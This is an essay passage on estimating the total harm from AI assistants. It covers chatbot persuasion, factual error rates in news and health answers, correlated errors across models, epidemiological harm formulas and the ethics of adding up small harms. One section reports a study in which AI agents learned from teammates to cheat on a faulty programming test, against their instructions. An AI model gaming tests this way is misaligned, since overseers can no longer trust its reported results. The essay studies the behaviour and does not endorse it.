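The one-point shift is also an assumption. Lin and colleagues measured support on a scale, and someone whose support for a candidate rises from 20 to 23 out of 100 will probably still vote for the opponent. Only people near the middle of the scale are likely to change their vote. For comparison, Vargiu and Nai put the effect of political advertising on vote choices at less than one percentage point.

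### Whether laboratory effects carry over

Sceptics have good reasons to expect effects outside experiments to be much smaller than those within them. Researchers pay participants to talk about politics for several minutes, which few people would otherwise do with a campaign's chatbot. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of this in which an advertisement on Meta offered people $1 to talk to a chatbot about politics. Of the 8,253 users who saw it, only 73 wrote at least two messages. The paper estimates that showing the advertisement to 130 million Americans would produce about 57,000 votes, even if every conversation was as persuasive as those in the laboratory.

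They also asked 12 academics and campaign professionals how much of a video advertisement's laboratory effect would remain in the real world. The median answer was 14%, but individual answers ranged from 1% to 60%, so expert opinion is a poor guide to the size of the real-world effect.

The study's cost estimates depend heavily on that guess. The main estimates are $48–74 per extra vote for chatbots and $100 for advertising, but the researchers assumed that advertisements would keep only 1% of their laboratory effect while chatbots would keep all of theirs. If advertisements kept 14%, the median figure, an extra vote from advertising would cost about $7, and chatbots would look like a poor investment for a campaign.

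Persuasion also fades, as the follow-up surveys show.

| Study | When researchers checked | Share of the effect left |
|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025, with GPT-4o | One month | 36–42% |
| Lin and colleagues, 2025 | One month | About a third |
| Chen and colleagues, 2025, on college fees for immigrants | Five weeks | About 40% |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026 | 5–10 months | 14% |

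In the last of these studies, the average effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9. AI did comparatively well, since human persuaders no longer had a detectable effect. But a conversation in spring would still have little influence on a vote in November.

In a real campaign, voters also hear from the other side. They may discount a source they consider partisan, and *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports that ChatGPT was less persuasive when people saw it as politically biased. This seems to conflict with the autocomplete experiments, in which warnings failed. Perhaps people can more easily resist an open argument than a view they have absorbed while writing.

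The harm from a slanted assistant also depends on what it replaces. Hackenburg and colleagues note that much existing political advocacy is selective or misleading. A voter who would otherwise have relied on a partisan website may be better informed after talking to a slightly slanted assistant.

A campaign has to pay to bring voters to its chatbot, but a popular assistant already has a huge audience, and some of its users ask about politics. *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* argues that popular content often reaches tens or hundreds of times more people than typical content, whereas the most persuasive messages are rarely that much more persuasive than average. By this reasoning, a mild slant in a widely used assistant could matter more than a highly persuasive propaganda bot that few people use. The slant would be weaker than in most experiments, where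 the AI was trying to persuade, but the study of history summaries suggests that it would still have some effect.

The experiments might understate the effect because participants had reason to be on guard. The people in the study by Lin and colleagues knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025). Someone who asks an assistant to explain a tax proposal has no such warning.

Repeated use could also offset fading. Suppose an assistant nudges a voter's opinion by one point every month, and a third of the accumulated effect lasts from each month to the next. The total just after each nudge approaches 1 + 1/3 + 1/9 + …, or 1.5 points, and stays there as long as the person keeps using the assistant. This assumes that repeated nudges add up in full. *Dynamic Persuasion* (Baum, Berinsky and colleagues, 2025) notes that academics and commentators have generally accepted that the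 effects of partisan media accumulate, but treats this as an assumption that needs testing. None of the AI experiments followed people through months of slanted answers.

The effects of rival assistants cancel out only if the assistants push opinion in opposite directions, by similar amounts, among similar numbers of voters. Models trained on much the same text may well lean the same way, and then competition between them would not help. If one assistant dominates, no rival offsets its slant. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that even if two campaigns use the same model against each other, its supplier could tilt the contest by deciding which positions the model will argue for.

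Misleading voters also harms them even when the effects cancel out in the election result. If two assistants each mislead 100,000 people in opposite directions, the vote totals stay the same, but 200,000 people have voted based on a false impression.

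## Factual errors repeated across millions of users

Assistants can mislead people by choosing which true facts to present, but they also make factual errors, and one model may repeat the same error to many users.

### Guessing and not knowing

Confident guessing counts as misalignment when training has rewarded it. An error reflects only a lack of ability when the model could not have known anything was wrong, such as when the only page it found was out of date.

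Ordinary scoring encourages models to guess. Suppose a test gives one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or for "I don't know". A model with a 20% chance of guessing right scores 0.2 points on average by guessing and nothing by answering "I don't know". If the test deducted a point for each wrong answer, the same guess would score 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 on average, and guessing would raise the model's average score only when it was more likely to be right than wrong.

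Kalai and colleagues at OpenAI argue that training and testing reward guessing, and suggest changing tests so that they no longer penalise uncertainty. *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, cites their argument as a possible explanation for why assistants so rarely express doubt. In that study, assistants refused to answer only 17 of 3,113 questions about the news.

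Many errors about the news look more like inability than misalignment. Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, traced over 70% of chatbots' errors to search, where the chatbot found nothing relevant or found a page with different details. For example, BBC Hindi reported that Indians make up 7% of the world's merchant sailors, but models used the 10–12% figure from English-language sources.

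When a question contained a false detail, the same chatbots' accuracy fell from 88–96% to 19–70%, and the most vulnerable model accepted the false detail 64% of the time. One would expect a model trained for approval to go along with a user's mistake, although the researchers did not test that explanation.

A wrong answer does the same total harm whether the model guessed or read an outdated page, but the remedies differ. Better search would help with outdated pages. To stop the guessing, developers would have to change what training rewards.

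### How often assistants are wrong

Published error rates vary widely, partly because researchers count different things as errors.

In the EBU study, journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries reviewed 2,709 answers given in May and June 2025 by the free versions of ChatGPT (GPT-4o), Copilot, Gemini (2.5 Flash) and Perplexity. They found at least one significant issue in 45% of the answers, but they defined issues broadly, and the most common was poor sourcing, such as a link to a page that did not support the claim. Significant inaccuracies, including misquotations, appeared in 20%. Three of the assistants named Francis as the current pope weeks after he died, and one of them, Copilot, gave the date of his death in the same answer.

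Suzgun and colleagues found fewer errors with newer models and a narrower test. In February 2026 they gave six chatbots 2,100 multiple-choice questions based on same-day BBC reporting in six languages. Gemini 3 Flash answered 95.6% correctly and GPT-5 answered 85.0%. The multiple-choice format made the task easier, and when the researchers removed the options in a one-day comparison, accuracy fell by 11–22 percentage points, depending on the model. Every chatbot did worst in Hindi, where average accuracy was 79%, compared with 89–91% in the other languages.

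For search, the main evidence concerns AI Overviews, the summaries Google places above its ordinary results. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* describes a test that the AI company Oumi ran for the *New York Times* on 4,326 searches. The overviews were correct 85% of the time in October 2025, when they ran on Gemini 2, and 91% in February 2026, after Google switched to Gemini 3. Oumi, which sells tools for building AI models, checked only whether an overview correctly answered the question, not whether everything else in it was true. Google objected that the questions, which came from a benchmark of difficult facts, were unlike real searches and that some of the reference answers were wrong.

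Search Engine Land combined the 9% error rate with Google's 5 trillion searches a year to suggest that tens of millions of answers an hour may be wrong. That estimate assumes an overview appears on every search. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) found one on only 13.7% of 55,393 trending searches. At that rate, the same arithmetic gives about 7 million wrong overviews an hour. This figure is still rough, because about half of the trending searches were about sport, and most people ask easier questions than those in the benchmark.

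Xu and colleagues also compared 98,020 claims in overviews with the pages they cited. The pages did not support 11% of the claims but contradicted only 2.7%. The 11% is not an error rate, because a claim can be true even if the cited page does not mention it.

Errors about health can do more damage. OpenAI reports that over 230 million people a week ask ChatGPT for health and wellness advice, according to *The risks of AI-generated health advice* (2026). In *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), Agnoli, Barna and colleagues entered 3,611 health questions into Google in September 2026 and got an overview for 96% of them. They used GPT-4.1 to grade the overviews against criteria physicians wrote for each question.

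Overall, 93.4% of the overviews passed a general check for false information. But for 2,065 questions, physicians had named a specific inaccurate or harmful claim to avoid, such as advice to check a patient's blood every two weeks for a drug that can become toxic within days. Among the overviews for those questions, 22.2% made at least one such claim (about 460 overviews, or 13% of all those graded). Some of these 460 had passed the general check, which suggests that reviewers miss many errors unless they know what to look for. The overviews did better in emergencies, recommending care with appropriate urgency 94.9% of the time.

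Recent chatbots make few major factual errors on some medical subjects. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* reports results for 150 answers from each model to patients' questions about respiratory health.

| Model | Clinically acceptable answers | Major factual errors | Major safety errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.5 | 88.0% | 2.7% | 3.3% |
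| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 81.3% | 5.3% | 6.0% |
| Grok 4.1 | 74.0% | 7.3% | 10.0% |

Accuracy improves unevenly from one version to the next. In *Comparison of ChatGPT-Generated Patient Information on Testicular Cancer Across Two Assessment Periods*, GPT-4o gave fully accurate answers to 53 of 61 questions in 2024, and ChatGPT-5.6 Luna did so for 57 in 2026. The difference could be due to chance, though no answer got worse. *Evaluating the accuracy of ChatGPT model versions for giving care-seeking advice* (Kopka, He and Feufel, 2026) tested how well 22 ChatGPT models judged whether a patient needed emergency care, ordinary care or none. The best model was right 74% of the time, and newer models were no better overall.

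### From error to harm

An error harms someone only if four things happen:

1. the model produces it;
2. the user does not notice it;
3. the user acts on it;
4. the action has a bad consequence.

Researchers have measured how often models produce errors far better than they have measured what happens next.

There is good evidence that people miss errors. Bean, Payne and colleagues, in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, asked 1,298 UK adults to read a scenario about a patient and work out what might be wrong and what the patient should do. Some had help from GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. Only 34% of the conditions these models suggested were correct. Participants listed fewer conditions in their final answers, but only 39% of those were correct, so they had little success in telling right suggestions from wrong ones. Two participants described the symptoms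 of a bleed around the brain in very similar words. A model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

Doctors can miss errors too. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered dermatology questions with help from a model. Their invitations did not mention that the model's answers or citations were wrong on some questions. The model's help made the physicians more accurate overall, but they relied on it even when it was wrong.

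In everyday use, people seldom look for information that contradicts an AI's answer. Xu and colleagues cite a randomised field experiment in which AI Overviews reduced clicks on ordinary search results by 38%. KFF, a US health policy organisation, found that most people who use AI or social media for health information are confident they can tell true from false. About half of US adults who get news from chatbots believe they have come across inaccurate information, according to a survey that Suzgun and colleagues cite, but such surveys can't measure errors that nobody noticed.

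The evidence that people act on errors is indirect. Fierce Healthcare's *3 in 10 adults turn to AI or social media* reports that KFF found about 42% of people who used AI for advice on physical health never followed up with a professional, though some of them presumably had a minor complaint and got a correct answer. West Health (2026) surveyed more than 5,500 US adults and found that over half of recent users consulted AI before or after seeing a doctor, which gives the doctor a chance to correct a mistake. Neither survey shows how often people followed wrong advice.

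None of these studies measures the consequences of wrong answers. To do that, researchers would have to follow people who received wrong answers and compare their health or finances with those of similar people who did not. *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes*, a review, describes an experiment in which evaluators judged only 31% of ChatGPT's answers to self-diagnosis questions correct. The review notes that the experiment did not record any actual misdiagnoses or delays in treatment. Individual cases show that serious harm is possible, but the share of errors that end in harm is unknown, so any estimate of total harm has to assume that share.

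### What people would otherwise use

An assistant's errors increase harm only if people would have been better informed without it. Bean and colleagues tested this with a control group told to use whatever they normally would at home, which was mostly web searches or their own knowledge. The control group had 1.76 times higher odds of identifying a relevant condition than people with an AI model. Both groups chose the right course of action, such as calling an ambulance or staying at home, in only about 43% of cases.

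The models had enough medical knowledge to name a relevant condition 95% of the time when the researchers gave them the full scenario. But people often left out important symptoms and did not always adopt a correct suggestion. Tests that give a model a complete, well-written question will therefore overstate how much it helps the public. These were older models, and newer ones may be better at asking for missing details.

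Trained users can benefit more. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* reports a randomised trial with 68 medical students. Those with a language model reached the correct diagnosis 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for those without one.

The general public's alternatives are often poor as well. *Evaluating digital triage symptom checker with historical triage-related adverse events* cites studies in which laypeople judged how urgently a patient needed care with 47–62% accuracy. It also cites a review that found laypeople, symptom checkers and language models were all moderately accurate on average.

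It is less clear whether AI Overviews are better than the search results beneath them. Agnoli and colleagues found that the pages cited in health overviews scored slightly lower on several measures of credibility than Google's top five results. Xu and colleagues, studying trending searches on all subjects, found the opposite. Both studies compared the quality of sources, not what a person would have learned from reading them. *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets* (2025), which covers 1,508 searches about pregnancy and baby care, found medical safeguards in only 11% of overviews, compared with 7% of featured snippets, the highlighted answers that Google also shows above its results.

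None of these studies compares AI with advice from friends or an ordinary visit to a doctor. So far, AI seems to supplement doctors more than it replaces them. In a KFF poll reported by PBS, about 8 in 10 US adults had sought health information from a professional in the past year, and about 3 in 10 had sought it from AI.

### Why a second AI may repeat the mistake

Someone who doubts an assistant's answer may ask another company's model the same question. This works best if the two models make different mistakes. Their errors are correlated if one model is more likely to be wrong when the other is, or if they tend to give the same wrong answer.

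*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on more than 14,000 four-option questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average. If they had picked among the three wrong options at random, they would have agreed a third of the time. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they were from different companies. More accurate models may therefore share a larger proportion of their mistakes.

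Suppose two models each get 10% of such questions wrong. If their errors were independent, they would give the same wrong answer to about one question in 300:

0.1 × 0.1 × 1/3 ≈ 0.003

Now suppose that the second model is wrong on half of the questions the first gets wrong, and that they then agree 60% of the time. They would give the same wrong answer to 3 questions in 100:

0.1 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.03

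When the two models agreed, they would be wrong about one time in 29, rather than one in 240. A second opinion would still help, since one model alone is wrong one time in ten, but agreement would be much weaker evidence than it seems.

Asking many models does not solve the problem. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but a user would not have known which one to believe.

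Some apparent errors are faults in the test. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examines 160 questions that all 37 models answered "incorrectly", and notes that models sometimes agreed with one another because the answer key was wrong. A faulty answer key would not explain the errors that Suzgun and colleagues found in Hindi, where models from four companies often made similar mistakes after relying on English sources. Fixing one company's model would leave such errors in the others.

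Correlated errors can also distort audits. Kim and colleagues show that a model grading another model's answers will mark a wrong answer as correct if it would have given the same answer. Agnoli and colleagues and Oumi reduced this risk by giving their AI graders physicians' criteria or known correct answers.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

Models can also pick up bad behaviour from one another while they work. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) studied this in AI agents, programs that use a model to carry out tasks with little supervision. The agents had to solve programming problems in which one of the automatic tests rejected correct code. An agent could pass that test only by cheating, which the instructions forbade.

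When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams with a shared record of everyone's work, 94% of agents who saw that the system had accepted a teammate's cheat went on to cheat, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Even when an AI reviewer rejected nearly every cheat, 59 of the 172 agents who saw one (34%) cheated.

Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each able to see the work of six neighbours. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Warnings from honest agents slowed the spread of cheating. After three rounds, 12% of agents were cheating, compared with 30% without warnings.

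The effect depended on the model and the task. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test all 84 times it saw an accepted cheat. When the networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments and used only programming tasks, so the results do not show how often cheating spreads in ordinary use or whether factual errors spread the same way.

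An agent that checks another's work after seeing its answer may copy the answer's faults, even if it would not have made the same mistakes alone. A checker that sees only the original question avoids this problem, but it may still make the same errors as the first model.

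## Estimating the total

Researchers have measured how often assistants flatter people or get facts wrong, but there is still no reliable total for the harm that follows. The formula for one is short:

total harm = people exposed × added probability of the outcome × severity − harm prevented

The added probability is the difference between a user's chance of a bad outcome with the model and without it. According to *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, the standard way to express risk in professional risk analysis is to multiply the probability of an outcome by a measure of its severity. The last term is the harm the model prevents, measured in the same unit.

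### How much of the formula researchers can fill in

*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* estimates how often chatbots in the United States encouraged suicidal thoughts or self-harm, or failed to discourage them. It puts weekly US chatbot users at about 34 million in January 2024 and 243 million in December 2025. OpenAI has reported that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Applying that rate to all chatbots gives about 4 million such conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025.

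The researchers also inferred from OpenAI's published test results that about 60% of ChatGPT's replies in these conversations were undesirable until July 2025, 20% from then until October, and 8% after that. These rates imply 2.4 million conversations with undesirable replies in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. The chatbots became safer per conversation, but the total rose because use tripled.

These figures are rough. They treat every chatbot as if it were ChatGPT, and OpenAI's tests used especially difficult conversations, so the 60% may be too high for ordinary ones. They also count replies rather than injuries. Nobody knows how much an undesirable reply raises a person's risk of self-harm, or how many people good replies protected.

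### Choosing a unit

Severity needs a unit, and the choice decides which harms count.

Deaths are the easiest outcome to compare, but counting only deaths leaves out injuries that people survive. Health researchers often measure lost years of healthy life instead. They count a year lost to early death as one year and a year of illness as a fraction of one, depending on how disabling the illness is. This works poorly for losses too slight to diagnose. *Applying methods of the global burden of diseases, injuries, and risk factors* explains that early estimates of the burden of lead counted damage to children's intelligence only if it took their IQ below 70. A later version added the range from 70 to 84, but still left out a child whose IQ fell from 105 to 100. Holtcamp (2012) points out in *Brain Tax* that an effect can be clinically insignificant for each child and still be a substantial burden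 for a population.

Measuring harm in money can account for small losses, such as a missed tax deduction, and lets analysts compare the harm with the cost of a fix. But estimates based on lost wages give more weight to high earners and none to people who have retired.

Surveys of well-being cover people of all incomes, but they miss harm that people do not feel. Someone may be content after an assistant has flattered them into a false belief, or report being highly satisfied with a chatbot they can no longer make a decision without. None of the four units measures distorted beliefs or lost independence unless they lead to something else, such as an illness or a bad investment. Researchers could report these harms separately, for example as the number of people who hold a particular false belief because of a model.

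Some studies of AI advice use severity ratings instead. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026) rates the likelihood and the severity of harm separately, each from 1 (negligible) to 7. On the severity scale, 2 means brief discomfort or a reversible problem, and 7 includes death and permanent disability. Such ratings can rank answers, but they cannot be used directly in the formula, because four cases of brief discomfort would total 8, more than the 7 for a death.

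### An example with 5,000 extra crises

Suppose a model has 100 million users, and 1 in 1,000 of them would have a mental-health crisis in any given month without it. This is the baseline, and it amounts to 100,000 crises a month. If the model raises the rate by 5%, its users have 105,000 crises, of which 5,000 are extra:

100,000,000 × 0.001 × 0.05 = 5,000

The attributable fraction is the share of cases among exposed people that would not have occurred without the exposure. One calculates it by dividing the extra cases by all the cases among users:

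5,000 / 105,000 ≈ 4.8%

A psychiatrist who treated 21 of these users would expect the model to have caused one of the crises, but could not tell which. The patient whose crisis it caused might have seemed likely to have one anyway, and many of the other 20 might also have discussed their problems with the model.

*Causal inference based on counterfactuals* warns against treating the fraction as the probability that an exposure contributed to one person's illness. An exposure can also bring forward a case that would have happened later. If a model brings a user's crisis forward from June to January, it contributed to the crisis, but the total for the year is unchanged. *Redundant causation from a sufficient cause perspective* calls all cases to which an exposure contributed "etiologic" and reserves "excess" for those that would not otherwise have occurred by the end of the study. Standard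 methods estimate excess cases, so they generally understate how many cases the exposure helped to cause, as *Causal models in epidemiology* explains.

The 5% figure would be hard to establish by comparing users with non-users, because people who are already lonely or distressed may be more likely to use a chatbot.

### How the answer changes

The table changes one part of the example at a time.

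| Assumption | Calculation | Net extra crises a month |
|---|---|---|
| Original example | 105,000 − 100,000 | 5,000 |
| The baseline is 1 in 10,000 | 10,500 − 10,000 | 500 |
| The baseline is 1 in 500 | 210,000 − 200,000 | 10,000 |
| Users would otherwise turn to an online forum that raises the rate by 3% | 105,000 − 103,000 | 2,000 |
| The forum raises the rate by 8% | 105,000 − 108,000 | −3,000 |
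| The model causes 5,000 crises and prevents 3,000 among other users | 5,000 − 3,000 | 2,000 |
| The model causes 5,000 crises and prevents 8,000 among other users | 5,000 − 8,000 | −3,000 |
| All the extra crises occur among a vulnerable 1% | 15,000 − 10,000 in that group | 5,000 |

The estimated total is proportional to the baseline rate, but the attributable fraction stays at 4.8% whatever that rate is. A different assumption about what people would otherwise use can turn the estimated harm into a benefit.

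A trial that compares crisis rates measures only the net effect, so benefits to some users can hide harms to others. Kallus (2022) proves in *What's the Harm?* that even a perfect experiment usually cannot show how many people a change has harmed, because nobody can observe the same person both with and without the change. In the original example, the data can only place the number of people harmed each month between 5,000 and 105,000. At the upper limit, the model would have prevented all 100,000 crises that were going to happen and caused 105,000 among other people. This is hardly believable, but the crisis rates alone cannot rule it out.

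Comparing groups of users can narrow the range. Suppose two halves of the users had the same baseline, and the rate then rose by 15% in one half and fell by 5% in the other. The net increase would still be 5,000, but the model would have harmed at least 7,500 people.

In the last row of the table, the vulnerable group is a million people whose baseline rate is 1 in 100, ten times the average. The overall total is the same as in the original example, but the vulnerable group's rate has risen by half, and a third of their crises are attributable to the model. A typical user faces no added risk, while each vulnerable user has an extra 1-in-200 chance of a crisis every month.

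There is some evidence that risk varies in this way. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* (2026) describes tests of nine chatbots with simulated users. The risk in these tests depended on the user's profile and usually built up over several turns. *Safe for Whom?* (2025) proposes rating the likelihood of harm for a particular user. For example, advice to take on a large debt is far more dangerous for someone with no income.

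In that last case, protecting the vulnerable group would solve the whole problem, but it wouldn't if the model raised everyone's rate by 5%. The vulnerable million would then have 500 of the extra crises, and everyone else would have 4,500. The epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose drew attention to this pattern in the 1980s. He cited figures on Down's syndrome showing that mothers under 30 had the lowest individual risk but about half of all cases, because they had 78% of the babies. *The Paradox of Suicide Prevention* gives the example of alcohol, where moderate drinkers account for most of the disease burden because there are so many of them.

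Rose's "prevention paradox" is that a measure can greatly benefit a population while offering little to each person who takes part. Removing the fault in the original example would prevent 5,000 crises a month but lower the average user's monthly risk by only 1 in 20,000, a reduction too small for many users to switch assistants.

### When one update affects everyone

The formula gives an average, and the actual total may be close to it or far from it. If the extra crises occurred independently, the monthly total would have a standard deviation of about 71 (the square root of 5,000) and would fall between about 4,860 and 5,140 in 19 months out of 20.

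Now suppose the company updates the model every month, and one update in ten has a fault that raises every user's risk by 50% until the next update. The other nine do no harm. The average is still 5,000 extra crises a month, but the total is zero in most months and 50,000 in a bad one. Someone who studied the model for six good months would conclude that it was safe.

Even a very weak link between users matters when there are so many of them. For n users who each have a probability p of an extra crisis, the variance of the total (the square of its standard deviation) is

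n × p × (1 − p) × (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

where ρ is the correlation between any two users' outcomes. With 100 million users, a correlation of just 0.0001 raises the standard deviation from 71 to about 7,000, which is more than the average total.

Real faults probably fall between these extremes, but sudden changes happen. The estimated share of undesirable replies about self-harm fell from 60% to 8% within a few months because OpenAI changed ChatGPT's default model. The sycophantic GPT-4o update reached users in two days. An estimate of total harm can therefore go out of date as soon as a company releases a new version.

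### Leaded petrol and Vioxx

Public-health researchers have estimated large total harms without being able to identify the victims. Leaded petrol is perhaps the clearest precedent. *Relation of blood lead levels and lead in gasoline* recounts that a group of workers at a New Jersey refinery fell ill from the lead additive in the 1920s. Most had convulsions and five died. Production stopped only briefly, and by the 1970s drivers almost everywhere were burning leaded petrol. The public was slowly poisoned for decades, without the immediate attention that the workers' sudden illness had attracted.

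McFarland, Hauer and Reuben (2022), in *Half of US population exposed to adverse lead levels in early childhood*, estimated that Americans alive in 2015 had lost about 824 million IQ points to lead exposure. They divided people into seven groups by their blood lead level in early childhood, multiplied the size of each group by the IQ loss expected at that level, and added up the results. The average loss was 2.6 points per person, but it reached 5.9 for people born from 1966 to 1970. No test can show what a particular person's IQ would have been without lead.

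The estimate covers lead from all sources, although petrol was the main one for most of the period. National blood tests began only in 1976, so the researchers inferred earlier levels from petrol sales. They counted only living people, so the total can fall without anyone recovering. They project that it will fall to about 709 million points by 2030, largely because the most exposed generations are dying.

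The painkiller Vioxx (rofecoxib) is a closer parallel to the crisis example, because heart attacks are common and a doctor cannot tell which ones a drug caused. Its maker, Merck, withdrew it in 2004. The following year, researchers at the US Food and Drug Administration and elsewhere estimated that it had probably caused 88,000–140,000 extra cases of serious coronary heart disease in the United States. They combined three kinds of figures:

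- about 107 million prescriptions, 17.6% of them for high doses;
- a heart-attack risk five times the normal level at high doses and twice the normal level at standard doses, from two clinical trials;
- a background rate of 7.9 to 12.4 heart attacks per 1,000 people per year.

The top of the published range is 1.59 times the bottom, and the higher background rate is 1.57 times the lower one, so the range reflects almost entirely uncertainty about the background rate. The relative risks were also uncertain. In the same researchers' study of Californian patients, Vioxx users had 1.59 times the odds of serious heart disease of people taking a similar drug, celecoxib. Their odds were 1.34 times those of people who had stopped taking such painkillers, a difference that could have been due to chance. *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib Using Real‐World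 Data*, a British study, found an increase of only about 18% in major cardiovascular events compared with past users. Using 18% for everyone in the American calculation would reduce the total to roughly 10,000–16,000.

Estimates of the deaths also differ widely. The American researchers cited a national fatality rate of 44% for such cases, which would imply about 39,000–62,000 deaths. *Why we need easy access to all data from all clinical trials* gives about 100,000 heart attacks but only about 10,000 deaths. An estimate for an AI model would probably be even less certain, because no trials measure its effect on serious outcomes as directly as clinical trials measure a drug's.

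### Whether benefits can offset harm to other people

The Vioxx total did not subtract the stomach problems the drug prevented, although doctors prescribed it because it caused fewer of them than older painkillers. In conventional risk analysis, a product is acceptable if its total benefits across all people outweigh its total risks. Ethics committees for clinical trials often apply a stricter test, under which each participant's expected benefits must outweigh that participant's risks.

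The two tests can give the same result. If a model causes 5,000 crises a month and prevents 8,000, and every user is equally likely to be helped or harmed, each user's risk falls by 3 in 100,000. Every user then has a reason to accept the model for their own sake. Thompson argues that what matters about Rose's paradox is that the same people bear the burdens of a preventive measure and receive its benefits. But if all 5,000 crises occur in the vulnerable 1%, those people are put at higher risk so that other users' risk can fall.

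Keating, in *Principles of risk imposition and the priority of avoiding harm*, objects to treating harms and benefits as interchangeable. He argues that serious injury damages a person's ability to pursue almost any goal, while few benefits improve that ability as much. He also holds that rules about risk must be justifiable to the potential victims as well as to those who gain. His argument is strong against subtracting hours saved on tax forms from mental-health crises, but weaker against subtracting prevented crises, because the people who would have had them also have a claim to protection. Withdrawing the model would leave 8,000 people a month to suffer crises it could have prevented. Some philosophers also object to adding up harms across people at all, which would rule out calculating a total.

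A developer can often avoid the trade-off. *Path-specific harm decomposition* (2026) points out that one treatment can help and harm people by different routes, as when a cancer drug improves survival but has severe side effects. An assistant might prevent some crises by encouraging people to call a doctor and cause others by agreeing with delusions. If retraining can stop the second behaviour without affecting the first, the 8,000 prevented crises don't justify leaving the fault in place. But fixes can have side effects too. The researchers who tested nine chatbots warned that making a model more empathetic could reduce openly harmful replies but increase emotional dependence.

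The net total is therefore most useful for deciding whether to keep a product on the market, and the gross harm is most useful for deciding whether to fix it. A developer that published only the net total could report an improvement in a year when its model harmed more people than before.

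## Whether many small harms can outweigh a great one

Any total of this kind adds up harms to different people, and some philosophers doubt that this always makes moral sense. Few of them object to counting ten deaths as worse than one, but philosophers disagree about whether enough very small harms, such as headaches, could together be worse than a death.

### Trivial harms and small risks of grave ones

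Suppose one fault in an AI assistant wastes an hour for each of 100 million users, and another gives each of them a one-in-a-million chance of dying. A typical user loses very little in either case, but the second fault kills about 100 people. Someone who thinks no number of wasted hours is as bad as a death can still regard the second fault as very serious. The earlier example of 5,000 extra crises a month resembles the second fault, because the average user's risk rises only slightly but some users suffer gravely.

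Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, calls it a mistake to ignore tiny chances when they affect many people or recur often. If nuclear engineers ignored every chance of one in a million or less, each of a reactor's many components could have a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe every day. With enough reactors, a catastrophe would soon follow. Parfit thinks that people should not ignore tiny effects on large numbers of people either, but grants that this is less obvious, because one can plausibly deny that a benefit nobody notices is a benefit, but not that a tiny chance is a chance.

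Norcross (1998), in *Great harms from small benefits grow*, uses risk to argue that enough headaches can outweigh a death. The first premise is that one death is better than five million people each running a one-in-a-million risk of dying, which would kill about five of them. The second is that five million people running that risk is better than all of them having a headache for a day. Many people would drive to a chemist for painkillers despite the slight risk of a fatal crash. If both premises are true, one death is better than five million headaches.

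The second premise is plausible largely because each person accepts a risk to avoid their own headache. A critic could approve of that exchange but still object when one person bears the whole loss and gets nothing in return.

### The case for adding

Parfit imagines a thousand torturers and a thousand victims. In the "Bad Old Days", each torturer turns a switch a thousand times on one victim's machine. No single turn makes a noticeable difference, but the victim ends up in severe pain, so the torturer acts wrongly. Later, each torturer instead presses a button that turns the switch once on all thousand machines. The victims suffer as much as before, although no torturer has made anyone's pain noticeably worse. Parfit concludes that these "Harmless Torturers" act just as wrongly as they used to.

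The same reasoning applies to benefits. Suppose a thousand wounded men are suffering from thirst in a desert, and a thousand other people each have a pint of water that they can pour into a cart, to be shared equally among the men. Each pint gives each man only an extra thousandth of a pint, but everyone should obviously contribute.

These cases show that small contributions to a great harm or benefit matter. They do not settle whether small harms to different people add up to something as bad as a great harm, because each of Parfit's victims ends up in severe pain, whereas nobody is in severe pain when a million people each have a mild headache.

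Norcross (1997), in *Comparing Harms*, addresses that question directly. The argument has three premises:

1. A large enough number of severe mutilations is worse than one death.
2. The same is true at each step down to a headache: enough broken ankles are worse than one mutilation, enough sprained ankles are worse than one broken ankle, and enough mild headaches are worse than one sprain.
3. "Worse than" is transitive, meaning that it carries along a chain. For example, if a broken leg is worse than a sprain, and a sprain is worse than a bruise, a broken leg must be worse than a bruise.

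It follows that some finite number of mild headaches is worse than a death, but that number could be enormous. If it took a thousand of the lesser harm to outweigh the greater one at each step, it would take a trillion headaches to outweigh one death, or about 125 for every person alive. One could therefore accept the argument and still doubt that any real product causes enough trivial harm to matter as much as a death.

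Anyone who rejects the first premise must hold that one death is worse than the severe mutilation of every sentient being in the universe, which Norcross finds incredible. The second premise is harder to assess because, even if enough cases of a slightly lesser harm always outweigh a greater one, the steps could keep shrinking and never connect a death to a headache, just as the series 1, 1½, 1¾ and so on never reaches 2. But Norcross's examples get from a death to a headache in a few large steps, so a critic would need to say which step fails.

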